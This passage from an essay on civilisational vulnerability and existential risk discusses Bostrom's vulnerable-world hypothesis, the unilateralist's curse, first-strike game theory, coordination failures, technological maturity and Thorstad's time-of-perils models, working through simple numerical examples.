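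If an attack takes five willing people and only one person in a million is willing, the chance that five people chosen at random would all be willing is about 1 in 10^30. The real chance is far higher because people with extreme beliefs seek each other out and recruit, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Even so, when an attack takes a team, N should be the number of capable groups with such beliefs, which is much smaller than the number of trained biologists. The protection that comes from needing a team may not last. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill and experience required, and a task that now takes a team might eventually take one person.

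### When everyone means well

People who want only to help can also cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people could each take some action alone, and each judges independently whether it would benefit everyone. The action will happen too often, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefit.

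In their model, an action has a true value, and each person's estimate of it contains a random error. Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead, so each person has about a 16 per cent chance of doing so by mistake. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with 20. Nobody in the model is selfish, and everyone's estimates are right on average. The formula is the same as for malicious actors, but p, each person's chance of causing the harm, is so much larger that a handful of people is enough to make the harm likely.

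Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and changes the climate for all of them.

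Their remedy, the "principle of conformity", is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could share their evidence, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting, or accept a group decision. In the example above, at least one of five people acting separately would take the harmful action 58 per cent of the time, but a majority vote would approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines.

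An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. They write that it is unclear whether conformity would have helped overall, and suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was useful. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, overstates what they concede when it treats this discussion as an admission that history counts against their argument.

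The objection is strong for actions whose failures are limited, because history is a fair guide to those. But we can learn little from history about an action that could kill a billion people, because nobody has taken one yet.

The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an action. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has a veto, so one member that is too pessimistic can stop a measure that would have helped everyone.

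### Halving the number of destroyers

Bostrom argues that halving the number of malicious people, his "apocalyptic residual", would cut type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be.

Suppose 8,000 people would use such a weapon. The number of users needed to cause devastation would depend on how many people each use killed. Halving the number of users to 4,000 would prevent devastation only if it took more than 4,000 users, but no more than 8,000, to cause it. If it took 4,000 or fewer, the remaining users would still be enough, and if it took more than 8,000, there would have been no devastation to prevent.

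Bostrom considers it roughly as likely that each user could kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The required number of users is then as likely to lie between 4,000 and 8,000 as between one and two, because both ranges cover one doubling. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is about 0.30 of a tenfold step. Halving the residual therefore removes 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, of the risk if the uncertainty covers three tenfold steps, and 0.30/6, or 5 per cent, if it covers six. In the example, devastation follows if the required number is anywhere from one to 8,000. That range covers 3.9 steps, so halving the residual removes about 8 per cent of the risk.

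This is consistent with Sotos's model, in which halving the number of dangerous people doubles the median lifetime, because doubling a lifetime helps little if it is still very short. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe over a fixed period, before and after halving the number of dangerous people.

| Catastrophes expected before halving | Chance before | Chance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
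| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Halving makes a large difference in the first two rows and almost none in the third. Someone who had no idea which row applied, and whose uncertainty spanned three to six factors of ten around the middle row, would again expect an average reduction of about 5 to 10 percentage points.

Bostrom's figure therefore applies to unknown weapons. If people knew that a weapon required about 5,000 users, halving the 8,000 would prevent devastation entirely. He also thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could help considerably while only certain specialists can use a new technology. Against unknown weapons, reducing the 8,000 to eight would remove about three-quarters of the risk, but that would mean changing the minds of 999 in every 1,000 of them.

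### Surviving for a very long time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year leaves a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that any constant risk, however small, reduces the chance of surviving for ever to zero.

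Long-run survival is possible if the risk of disaster falls quickly enough. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of surviving for ever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 81 per cent. More than half of the total risk falls in the first century.

A hazard that keeps falling can still be fatal if it falls too slowly. Suppose it is again 10 per cent in the first century, then half of that initial level in the second, a third of it in the third, a quarter of it in the fourth, and so on. Civilisation would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years, far better than under a constant hazard. Yet the chance of survival would keep shrinking towards zero, because the sum of the risks from each century grows without limit.

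If N people are each capable of causing a catastrophe, and each has a small chance p of doing so, the hazard is roughly Np. For the hazard to fall, p has to fall faster than N grows. If N doubled every century, for example, p would have to fall by three-quarters every century to halve the hazard. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that economic growth might help lower the hazard by bringing protective technology sooner and making societies more willing to pay for safety.

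Making copies is another way to lower the hazard. Eubanks gives the example of data on a disk with a 50 per cent chance of failing each year. The owner replaces any disks that fail and adds one more every year, so there are two in the second year and three in the third. The data then has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever, even though no disk becomes more reliable. But this works only if the disks fail independently. If something also has a constant yearly chance of destroying every copy at once, the chance of surviving for ever is zero again, and the same would be true of a civilisation spread across many stars.

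## When does a world that cannot coordinate become hostage to such technology?

Poor coordination is often harmless. Countries have never agreed on a standard electrical plug, and the main result is that travellers carry adapters. A failure to coordinate leads to devastation only if five conditions hold at the same time:

1. Somebody has discovered a way to cause devastation.
2. Enough actors can obtain the means. This might take several hundred people if each weapon destroys one city, but a single state is enough if it has a large nuclear arsenal.
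3. Some of these actors have a motive or an incentive to use it.
4. Protection is missing or arrives too late.
5. Nobody can stop everyone who would use it.

The argument fails if any of these conditions is false. Without the first, people who want to destroy civilisation have no way to do it. Without the second, the means exist but the wrong people can't get them, as is roughly the case with terrorists and nuclear weapons today. Pedestrians are mostly safe from drivers because the third condition is false in their case, since nearly all drivers could run them over but don't want to. The fourth is false for a plague to which everyone is already immune. The fifth is false if police can intercept every attempt, or if states can make each other keep their agreements.

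Someone who gave each condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all five at only about 33 per cent. A story can be plausible at every step and still unlikely as a whole. For catastrophes involving AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires separate explanations of the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover. Losing any chance to recover matters for extinction but not for Bostrom's devastation, which humanity could survive. But there may be many dangerous technologies. If five each had an independent 33 per cent chance of meeting all the conditions, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86 per cent.

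### When fear is a sufficient motive

Two powerful states may have an incentive to attack each other even if neither wants anything from the other. Suppose two rivals could each destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them.

| | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wait** | 0 | −100 |
| **Strike** | −1 | −60 |

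A state that thinks its rival will strike with probability q expects a payoff of −100q if it waits and −1 × (1 − q) − 60q, or −1 − 59q, if it strikes. Striking is better when q exceeds 1 in 41, or about 2.4 per cent, so even a government that was 97 per cent sure of its rival's peaceful intentions would do better to attack.

q can be that high even if the rival isn't aggressive. Suppose both governments are peaceful, but the first thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the second is frightened enough to strike. The first should then strike. If the second can follow this reasoning, it should strike too, although it had no wish to before. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

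Now suppose that each side has submarines that would survive an attack and hit back. A state that strikes a waiting rival loses 90, and if both strike, each loses 100. The expected value of striking is −90 × (1 − q) − 100q, or −90 − 10q, while waiting is still worth −100q. Striking would be better only if q were greater than 1, which is impossible. Even a state certain of being attacked would gain nothing by striking first.

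Fear of attack gives a state no reason to strike first here, because striking no longer reduces the damage it will suffer if its rival attacks. Even if retaliation is less than perfect, the heavy loss from striking a waiting rival leaves a margin of safety. If striking reduces a state's loss in an attack from 100 to 95, the state should still wait unless it is about 95 per cent sure of being attacked. But if the loss from striking a waiting rival is only 1, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

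It took time for both superpowers to be able to retaliate reliably after a nuclear attack. Bostrom notes that before then, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike. The United States tried keeping some of its nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and made accidents more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack if there were enough of them, but a force that large would also threaten the other side's missiles. Submarines avoided much of this problem because they were hard to find.

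Nuclear-armed submarines may become easier to find. A paper by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Sensors would be decades ahead of planners' expectations even before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines was first deployed. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, warns that widespread sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may put mobile nuclear forces at risk. An attacker might then be able to disarm a rival without using nuclear weapons, but it would have to destroy almost all of the rival's nuclear forces at once. With a 90 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of sinking them all, and one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

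A third nuclear power complicates the game. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that any two of three equal powers could together gain first-strike superiority over the third, so states can no longer rely on mutual vulnerability. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the case for seeking a superior arsenal. Two allies have twice as many warheads as one, but the extra warheads are little use against submarines that neither ally can find. A state that seeks superiority also makes a first strike less dangerous for itself, which gives its rivals a reason to raise their estimate of q.

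Reassurance can prevent war in the original game, because each side would rather wait if it trusted the other to wait. Bostrom also considers a world in which aggression is advantageous, perhaps because new technology has made land or raw materials far more valuable. If striking a peaceful rival brought a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 1, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone couldn't prevent war, because each side would do better to strike no matter what it expected the other to do. Both would then lose 60, although both could have had 0 by waiting.

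*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. Both of these situations arise in the model, as does a third, in which each state pauses out of self-interest because the expected harm from a catastrophe is so great. Technology that would destroy its owner along with everyone else may therefore need less coordination than technology that favours whoever uses it first. But governments will pause for this reason only if they recognise the danger. A state that thinks the risk is 1 per cent when it is really 50 per cent may race when it would have paused had it known the true risk.

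### A small gain for everyone

A much weaker incentive can be enough when billions of people each do a little damage. In Bostrom's example, saving less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an act that devastates civilisation when that many people do it.

Suppose everyone earns $20,000 a year, the act saves 1 per cent of that, or $200, and the resulting devastation halves incomes for ten years. This costs each of eight billion people $100,000. Divided among the four billion acts that caused it, the total loss is $200,000 per act. But that damage is spread over the whole world, so the person who did it bears only 1/400 of a cent, and self-interest clearly favours taking the $200.

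More altruism would help only up to a point. If it took a gain of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent to tempt half of people, the change would prevent disaster only where the gain lies between 1 and 2 per cent.

Governments can do better than this with ordinary penalties. If the police catch one offender in ten, a fine of more than $2,000 makes the act unprofitable. Fines would not deter a lone attacker who wanted to destroy civilisation whatever the penalty.

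Bostrom worries that too few states would agree to impose the rule. How serious this problem is depends on how the damage builds up. If each act adds the same amount, a country with 1 per cent of the world's population suffers $2,000 of the damage from every act, so it would gain by banning the act at home even if no other country did. If there is no damage until half of humanity takes part, the country's ban makes a difference only when participation is close to that threshold. Each government then has a reason to hope that others will make the sacrifice.

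### Ladish's argument and Hanson's objection

The argument so far is conditional, but Jeffrey Ladish argues in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction* (2020) that its conditions will eventually hold. He thinks fear of rivals leads people to take the greatest risks. Physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build it first, and a similar fear of the Soviet Union led to the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union produced large quantities of anthrax, plague and smallpox because it feared an American programme. As far as Ladish knows, the United States had nothing comparable at the time.

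Even without fear, people invent things for profit, prestige or the good of others. Inventors can become famous, but Ladish doubts that anyone has heard of a risk analyst who prevented a dangerous invention. He adds that, because of the unilateralist's curse, it isn't enough for 90 per cent of researchers to avoid a dangerous area. Existing rules mostly cover known dangers, and no international process checks whether a new kind of experiment might be a black ball.

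Ladish thinks the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people expected, and that such efforts have bought time. He thinks coordination is necessary but not sufficient, since even a united world could make a fatal discovery by accident.

His history is good evidence that rivals will build terrible weapons, but weaker evidence for extinction. No state has used those weapons to end civilisation, and one likely reason is that its rivals could still retaliate after being attacked. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the "will" in the title was "WAY too strong". Ladish replied that his main assumption was continued progress in fields such as computing and biotechnology. He could imagine 100 to 500 years passing without a black ball, but would be quite surprised if none had appeared after 1,000 to 100,000 years.

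Hanson replied that this assumed far more than progress. Ladish agreed that he was also assuming people would discover a self-sustaining process that ended in extinction, such as the spread of an engineered organism or an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Hanson said this did not fit any past experience of technology. Ladish agreed, but thought it fitted the history of evolution, in which new kinds of organism have sometimes replaced older ones on a large scale. Hanson replied that species tend to improve without any single improvement destroying them.

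Hanson's argument is the stronger one. Evolutionary replacement is a reason to worry about creating a competitor to humanity, but it does not show that technology in general ends in self-destruction. Ladish's long timescales give his argument some force. A one in 1,000 chance of extinction each century adds up to about 63 per cent over 100,000 years. But that calculation assumes the risk never falls, and a civilisation might become much safer long before then.

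Another reader doubted that international coordination has ever limited war, and suggested that it can make war more likely. The alliances of 1914 helped spread the First World War, and the League of Nations did little to prevent the Second. Ladish cited the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as a counterexample, but acknowledged that the coordination he wants is unprecedented and may not be possible. The alliances of 1914 are a poor test of his argument because each coordinated some states against others, but they do show that coordination can be dangerous when it excludes rivals.

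### Does competition punish caution?

The 2026 essay *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* suggests that civilisations might fail to protect themselves even from a danger they understand. Its author imagines that Cthulhu, a monster from horror fiction, is asleep in the Pacific and will destroy humanity in about 200 years. Everybody has seen good evidence of the danger, and people could prevent it by cooperating and spending a large but affordable sum, but the author predicts that they would almost certainly fail.

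The reasoning is that preparation costs money now and brings no advantage over rivals. A leader who pays for it loses ground to one who spends the same money on growth, weapons or popular welfare programmes. People who care about survival therefore lose power to people who don't, and the effort to prepare weakens over time. The author calls this "extinctive pressure" and compares resisting it to sailing against the wind, which is possible but slow. The author also says that the full model could easily be wrong.

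Foresight is not enough to escape the problem, according to the essay. Someone who correctly predicts an upheaval in ten years and prepares for it will be weaker than their rivals for the first nine, and may have little influence when the upheaval comes. One reader replied that the essay assumes nearly perfect competition and almost no planning. The real world mixes competition with organised action, as when governments agreed to phase out the CFC gases that were damaging the ozone layer.

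Much depends on how much protection costs. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 2.9 per cent because it spends more on protection. After 200 years the first economy is about 21 per cent larger. That is a real disadvantage, but hardly enough to remove the cautious country from world politics. The pressure to cut protection would be far stronger if it took 10 or 20 per cent of national output, or if being slightly behind meant losing a war.

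The essay's one exception is that caution can be an advantage when disasters are common enough to reward preparation and mild enough to leave survivors, which is how animals came to have immune systems. Its author thinks existential threats are too rare and too severe for this. A reader answered that such selection is everywhere, because groups compete as well as their members. Tribes whose members thought only of themselves died out, the reader argued, and the same may be true of nations. Another reader objected that there are too few societies for selection among them to have much effect. A third pointed out that societies can become cautious without dying out, by copying their neighbours and learning from collapses elsewhere.

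These replies work well for threats that strike one society at a time but are much weaker for a threat to everyone at once. If a comet kills everyone, no cautious neighbour survives to set an example. And if one country pays to deflect the comet, countries that paid nothing benefit just as much.

The whole world could learn from near misses if it survives them and people can see what caused them. One reader worried that advanced technology weakens this kind of learning, because a tribe can easily see who is taking more than their share, but nobody may be able to trace a pathogen to the attacker who released it. The essay's author, who is Ukrainian, believes that a more competent Russian invasion would have succeeded because Ukraine had neglected its defences. The first attack failed, and the country then reorganised itself around survival. The example supports the claim that competition can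 leave a society unprepared, but it also shows how quickly a society can change after surviving a shock.

The hypothesis is also less convincing where one actor can protect everybody. A rich country might deflect a comet alone, since its own survival would be worth far more than the cost. But no country can prevent home-made plagues alone, because an attacker could release one anywhere.

### What could end uncontrolled competition?

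In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what would free people from this kind of pressure. He is concerned with an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

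He identifies three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate states, or a strong advantage for defence. A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are harmful but give competitors an advantage. States might create such a government voluntarily, or a state whose economy or weapons had pulled far ahead might conquer the rest. Human societies have generally become larger over time, but no state has ever ruled the world, and one that did might later break up.

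Separate actors can sometimes coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered locations and assigned them by lot. Each boat moved one place every day, so everybody had a turn at the best spots, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the conditions that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found to favour such arrangements: small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor one another, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Many shared resources lack these conditions. States are few enough to form a small group, but they often can't monitor each other's weapons research.

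Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even two rational states may fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Both know the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The first therefore expects 50 from war and the second 30. Any peaceful division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

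Private information can eliminate this range. Suppose the first country has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, so it will demand at least 70. The second country, which doesn't know about the weapon, puts the first's chance at 55 per cent and will concede no more than 65. The first country could reveal the weapon to explain its confidence, but doing so might make the weapon useless. Assadi suggests that new cryptography may one day let states prove a particular fact without revealing anything else, but he adds that technology might equally make deception easier.

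A first-strike advantage also narrows the range. If attacking first adds eight percentage points to either side's chance of winning, the first country will accept no less than 58 and the second will concede no more than 62. This shrinks the range from 20 points to four, and the range disappears once the advantage exceeds ten points. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* holds that advantages large enough to eliminate the range are rare, but that smaller ones can contribute to wars with other causes.

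The second obstacle is that states can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose the two countries agree on a 60–40 split, and the new territory raises the first country's chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent. The first country could then demand between 70 and 90, leaving its neighbour 10 to 30. The neighbour expects 30 from fighting now, so it may prefer to fight before the balance shifts. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and conflicts over sources of future power to this mechanism, in which large, rapid shifts of power can lead to war.

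Inventions that shift power quickly are therefore especially hard to bargain over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that superintelligence would be an extreme case, because the first country to develop it might gain a decisive advantage over all the others. The threat of losing trade and military cooperation normally discourages a country from breaking a treaty, but it would mean little to a country that no longer needed other countries.

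Assadi discusses two remedies. States could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke an agreement, or rivals could jointly build machines to enforce it. Deposits seem promising for environmental treaties, but no deposit is likely to outweigh the prize of dominating the world. Joint machines would need software that both sides could trust. In a 2015 contest, programmers competed to write disarmament-checking software that looked correct but could give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

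If defence had a strong enough advantage, nobody would need to coordinate. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years largely because farming peoples could not easily reach them. A society in a similar position could ignore its competitors without risking conquest.

Assadi shows how a reader's own beliefs set a minimum probability for an evolutionary future, though he doesn't estimate the probability himself. Someone who gives each of the three ways of preventing it a 30 per cent chance of success, assuming that the earlier ones fail, must put the chance of an evolutionary future at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or at least 34 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to be about 80 per cent confident in each one. This calculation assumes that nothing else, including earlier human extinction, could prevent such a future.

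His three remedies were designed for competition, and they are less effective against a person who simply wants to destroy. A treaty between states doesn't stop a lone attacker unless each state can police its own population. Border defences that stop an army may still let in a virus. Wider agreement on values would make bargaining easier, but it would not help if one person who rejected those values could cause a catastrophe.

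### The weakest conditions

For attacks by small groups, the first two conditions have the least support. Nobody knows of a cheap method that would let a few people devastate civilisation, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to kill on the scale it wanted even though it had money and scientists. The third and fifth conditions are much better supported, because some people do want mass destruction and no government can reliably stop every small group. The world therefore depends heavily on such weapons remaining difficult to make, which nobody can guarantee.

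For nuclear war between states, the first two conditions already hold, and there is no adequate defence against a large attack. The condition least fully met is the incentive to strike, which secure retaliation has kept low. In the example above, the two peaceful governments have an overwhelming reason to wait when their weapons would survive an attack. If only that changes, they attack on a 3 per cent suspicion.

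When many people each do a little damage, they usually have an incentive to do it, but it is less clear how large the total harm would be and whether people would lack protection from it. Damage that builds up over decades often gives people time to find a substitute, as they did for CFCs. The danger is greatest if the harm stays hidden until it is too late to reverse, or if every substitute costs more than people are willing to pay.

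## Would the danger end at technological maturity?

A dangerous technology may lack a remedy because nobody has invented one yet, or because no adequate remedy is possible. The difference matters most at technological maturity, when there is almost nothing left to discover. If every dangerous invention has an affordable remedy, a mature civilisation has them all, and it was in danger only while it had some of the weapons without their remedies. But if even one cheap weapon has no remedy, a mature civilisation is as exposed to that weapon as it was when the weapon was invented.

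Bostrom says that protective technologies should ideally arrive before the weapons they protect against. This advice is most useful if the danger comes from the order of discovery. He adds that good ordering alone cannot deal with cases "where destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity", but he does not develop the idea.

### Inventions that disarm other inventions

In the simplest version of Bostrom's urn, a ball's colour doesn't depend on when it is drawn, so a civilisation that keeps drawing will eventually reach any black ball the urn contains. Defenders of rapid technological progress object that this leaves out protective inventions, which change how dangerous other inventions are. Several unrelated advances might protect against the same weapon. Better vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could each make an engineered pathogen survivable, and home-made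 nuclear bombs would do less harm if people could afford to live far apart. Bostrom himself already goes beyond the simple urn in this way when he describes vulnerabilities that close.

Some of these defenders estimate that harmless inventions outnumber black balls by at least 500 million to one, and conclude that every black ball almost certainly has an antidote. This doesn't follow, because the number of harmless inventions doesn't show that any of them works against a particular weapon. Better shoes and calculators, for example, are no help against a plague. They also argue that if maturity is safe, every dangerous technology must have a remedy. That is true, but it doesn't show that maturity is safe, which is the point in dispute.

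Even if every danger has a remedy, a civilisation may not survive long enough to find them all. Suppose there are ten dangerous inventions, each with one antidote that is equally likely to arrive before or after it. If a danger that arrives before its antidote is always fatal, the chance of reaching maturity is 1 in 2^10, or about one in 1,000. If civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each such danger, its chance of reaching maturity is about 60 per cent. Maturity is perfectly safe in both cases, so we can infer little from its safety about the chance of reaching it.

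### What a ceiling changes

Once there is nothing left to discover, Bostrom's type 0 vulnerability, in which a new technology has a hidden and disastrous flaw, would largely disappear. Defenders would also know every possible weapon and could spend centuries preparing for them.

Defenders would also lose any technical lead over attackers. Pilz and colleagues explain that the biggest spenders on AI tend to stay ahead even as costs fall, because the improvements that let others catch up with yesterday's models also help the leaders build better ones. This works only while there is room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have had almost nothing to gain and smaller developers have been able to catch up. If the same were true of weapons and defences, the police could not count on having better tools than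 criminals. They would probably still have far more tools, which would help wherever numbers matter.

The outcome would then depend on whether attackers could raise enough money for the cheapest possible attack, and whether society would pay for the cheapest adequate protection. A mature economy would be very rich, which would help society pay for protection but also give some attackers more to spend. If complete protection against home-made plagues cost 2 per cent of world output, it could be a routine expense, like fire safety. If it cost twice the world's output, it would be unaffordable, and further research could not make it cheaper.

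Other things would also keep changing after technology stopped advancing. Governments would still fall, equipment would still wear out, and each generation would include some people who wanted to cause destruction. In the earlier example of software flaws, defenders win once they can find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Technological maturity would guarantee this only if programmers had learned to write software without flaws or had stopped writing software.

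### What each side would have

The philosopher David Thorstad posted the essay *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* online in 2022. One reader replied that existential risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived that long. In the reader's view, cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, small local factories would let production recover from disruption, and automated policing could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Most of these advances would greatly help defenders, but some would also help attackers.

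Monitoring would become much cheaper, but the activities being monitored might become smaller and easier to hide. Enriching uranium now takes a large industrial plant. If mature technology made it possible in a garage, inspectors would need to be able to look inside every garage. Bostrom sees a strong trend towards better monitoring of physical space, but is less sure about the digital world, where encryption and anonymity tools have spread.

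Tools for repair could likewise be used to cause harm. A local factory that could make almost anything from common materials would be excellent for rebuilding a town's water supply after a disaster. It could also make weapons, unless its designers could block dangerous products in a way its owners could not undo.

Backups are more clearly protective. People could store seeds, records and machinery, and some people could always live in sealed shelters. These backups would help most against accidents and attackers who didn't know where to find them. They would be useless against a process that consumed the whole planet, unless some were kept off the planet.

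The most worrying weapon would be one that no defence could stop even in principle. If a cheap device could destroy the Earth by making empty space decay into a different state, the vulnerability would be permanent. Nobody has shown that such a device is possible. Nuclear weapons might also be impossible to defend against. Pathogens look more manageable, because general defences such as clean air can keep them from reaching people.

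Reliable agreements might be the greatest benefit of technological maturity, if machines could enforce treaties that rival states cannot now trust each other to keep. A detector or filter can remove a vulnerability because it works even in a badly governed world, whereas an enforced treaty would stop people from using a weapon but leave it as destructive as ever. In Bostrom's terms, the world would be stabilised but still vulnerable, and the danger would return if enforcement failed.

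### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many planets produce intelligent life, which discovers science and suddenly gains enormous power to save or take lives. Some civilisations place limits on what they do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly suggested that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over about the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes at one in 10,000. Like Sagan, he thinks the underlying problem is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom.

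This view would explain why this century might matter so much. In 1984 Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives. If humanity is a century or two away from lasting safety, preventing extinction now could save a future of millions of years.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, points out a tension in this view. Its supporters think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, but future technology will probably be even more powerful, which by the same reasoning should raise the risk. They need a separate reason to expect risk to fall, and their view requires it to fall very far.

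### How much one catastrophe matters

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If r is 20 per cent, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three centuries 0.512, and so on. These chances add up to (1 − r)/r, or four, so humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it can expect to survive 999.

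Now suppose that people remove all of this century's risk but leave later risks unchanged. They are certain to survive this century and can expect another four after it, so their expected survival rises from four centuries to five. In the safer world, it rises from 999 to 1,000. Removing all risk for a century adds one century in both cases.

Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. Reducing it by one percentage point gains only a twentieth of a century if the risk starts at 20 per cent, but half a century if it starts at 2 per cent. Believing that risk is high and will stay high is therefore a reason to value such work less. Thorstad reckons that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than lowering the risk by a trillionth.

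Having later centuries be worth steadily more helps only a little. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one, the twentieth 400 times as much, and so on. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth as much as 4.5 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 per cent in every century, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2 per cent.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. The table shows Thorstad's figures for how many centuries are gained by removing a tenth of this century's risk. He assumes that the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period and then falls to the level at the top of each column.

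| Length of dangerous period | Falls to 1% | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Large gains require both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

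When the dangerous period is short, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Removing a given share of this century's risk helps most when this century is likely to be fatal but the remaining dangerous centuries are not. If the danger lasts two centuries, each with a 20 per cent risk, the chance that the first is fatal and the second would not have been is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. With a 10 per cent risk in each, the chance is 9 per cent. One reader of Thorstad's 2022 essay calculated that, at Ord's estimate of one in six, greater risk makes prevention more valuable as long as the dangerous period lasts less than 600 years.

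### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect safety: greater wisdom, economic growth and settlement of other planets. He thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will develop virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals do not. Thorstad replies that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people became part of a united world, it would have only 20 times as many people to care about. He thinks this could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important to its government. By comparison, cutting the risk from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent would be a 2,000-fold reduction.

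That comparison understates the value of unity because it counts coordination only as a way of making governments care more. In the earlier first-strike example, two peaceful states attack each other out of mutual fear. If they formed a single state, they would have no reason to attack. Thorstad's stronger objection is that nobody has explained how the world would become so united, or why it would happen soon.

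He sets aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Bostrom calls a world order with a single highest authority a singleton. One commenter on the 2022 essay thought this possibility was by far the strongest argument for a time of perils, but also thought that new ways of organising people might achieve similar stability.

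### How sure does anyone need to be?

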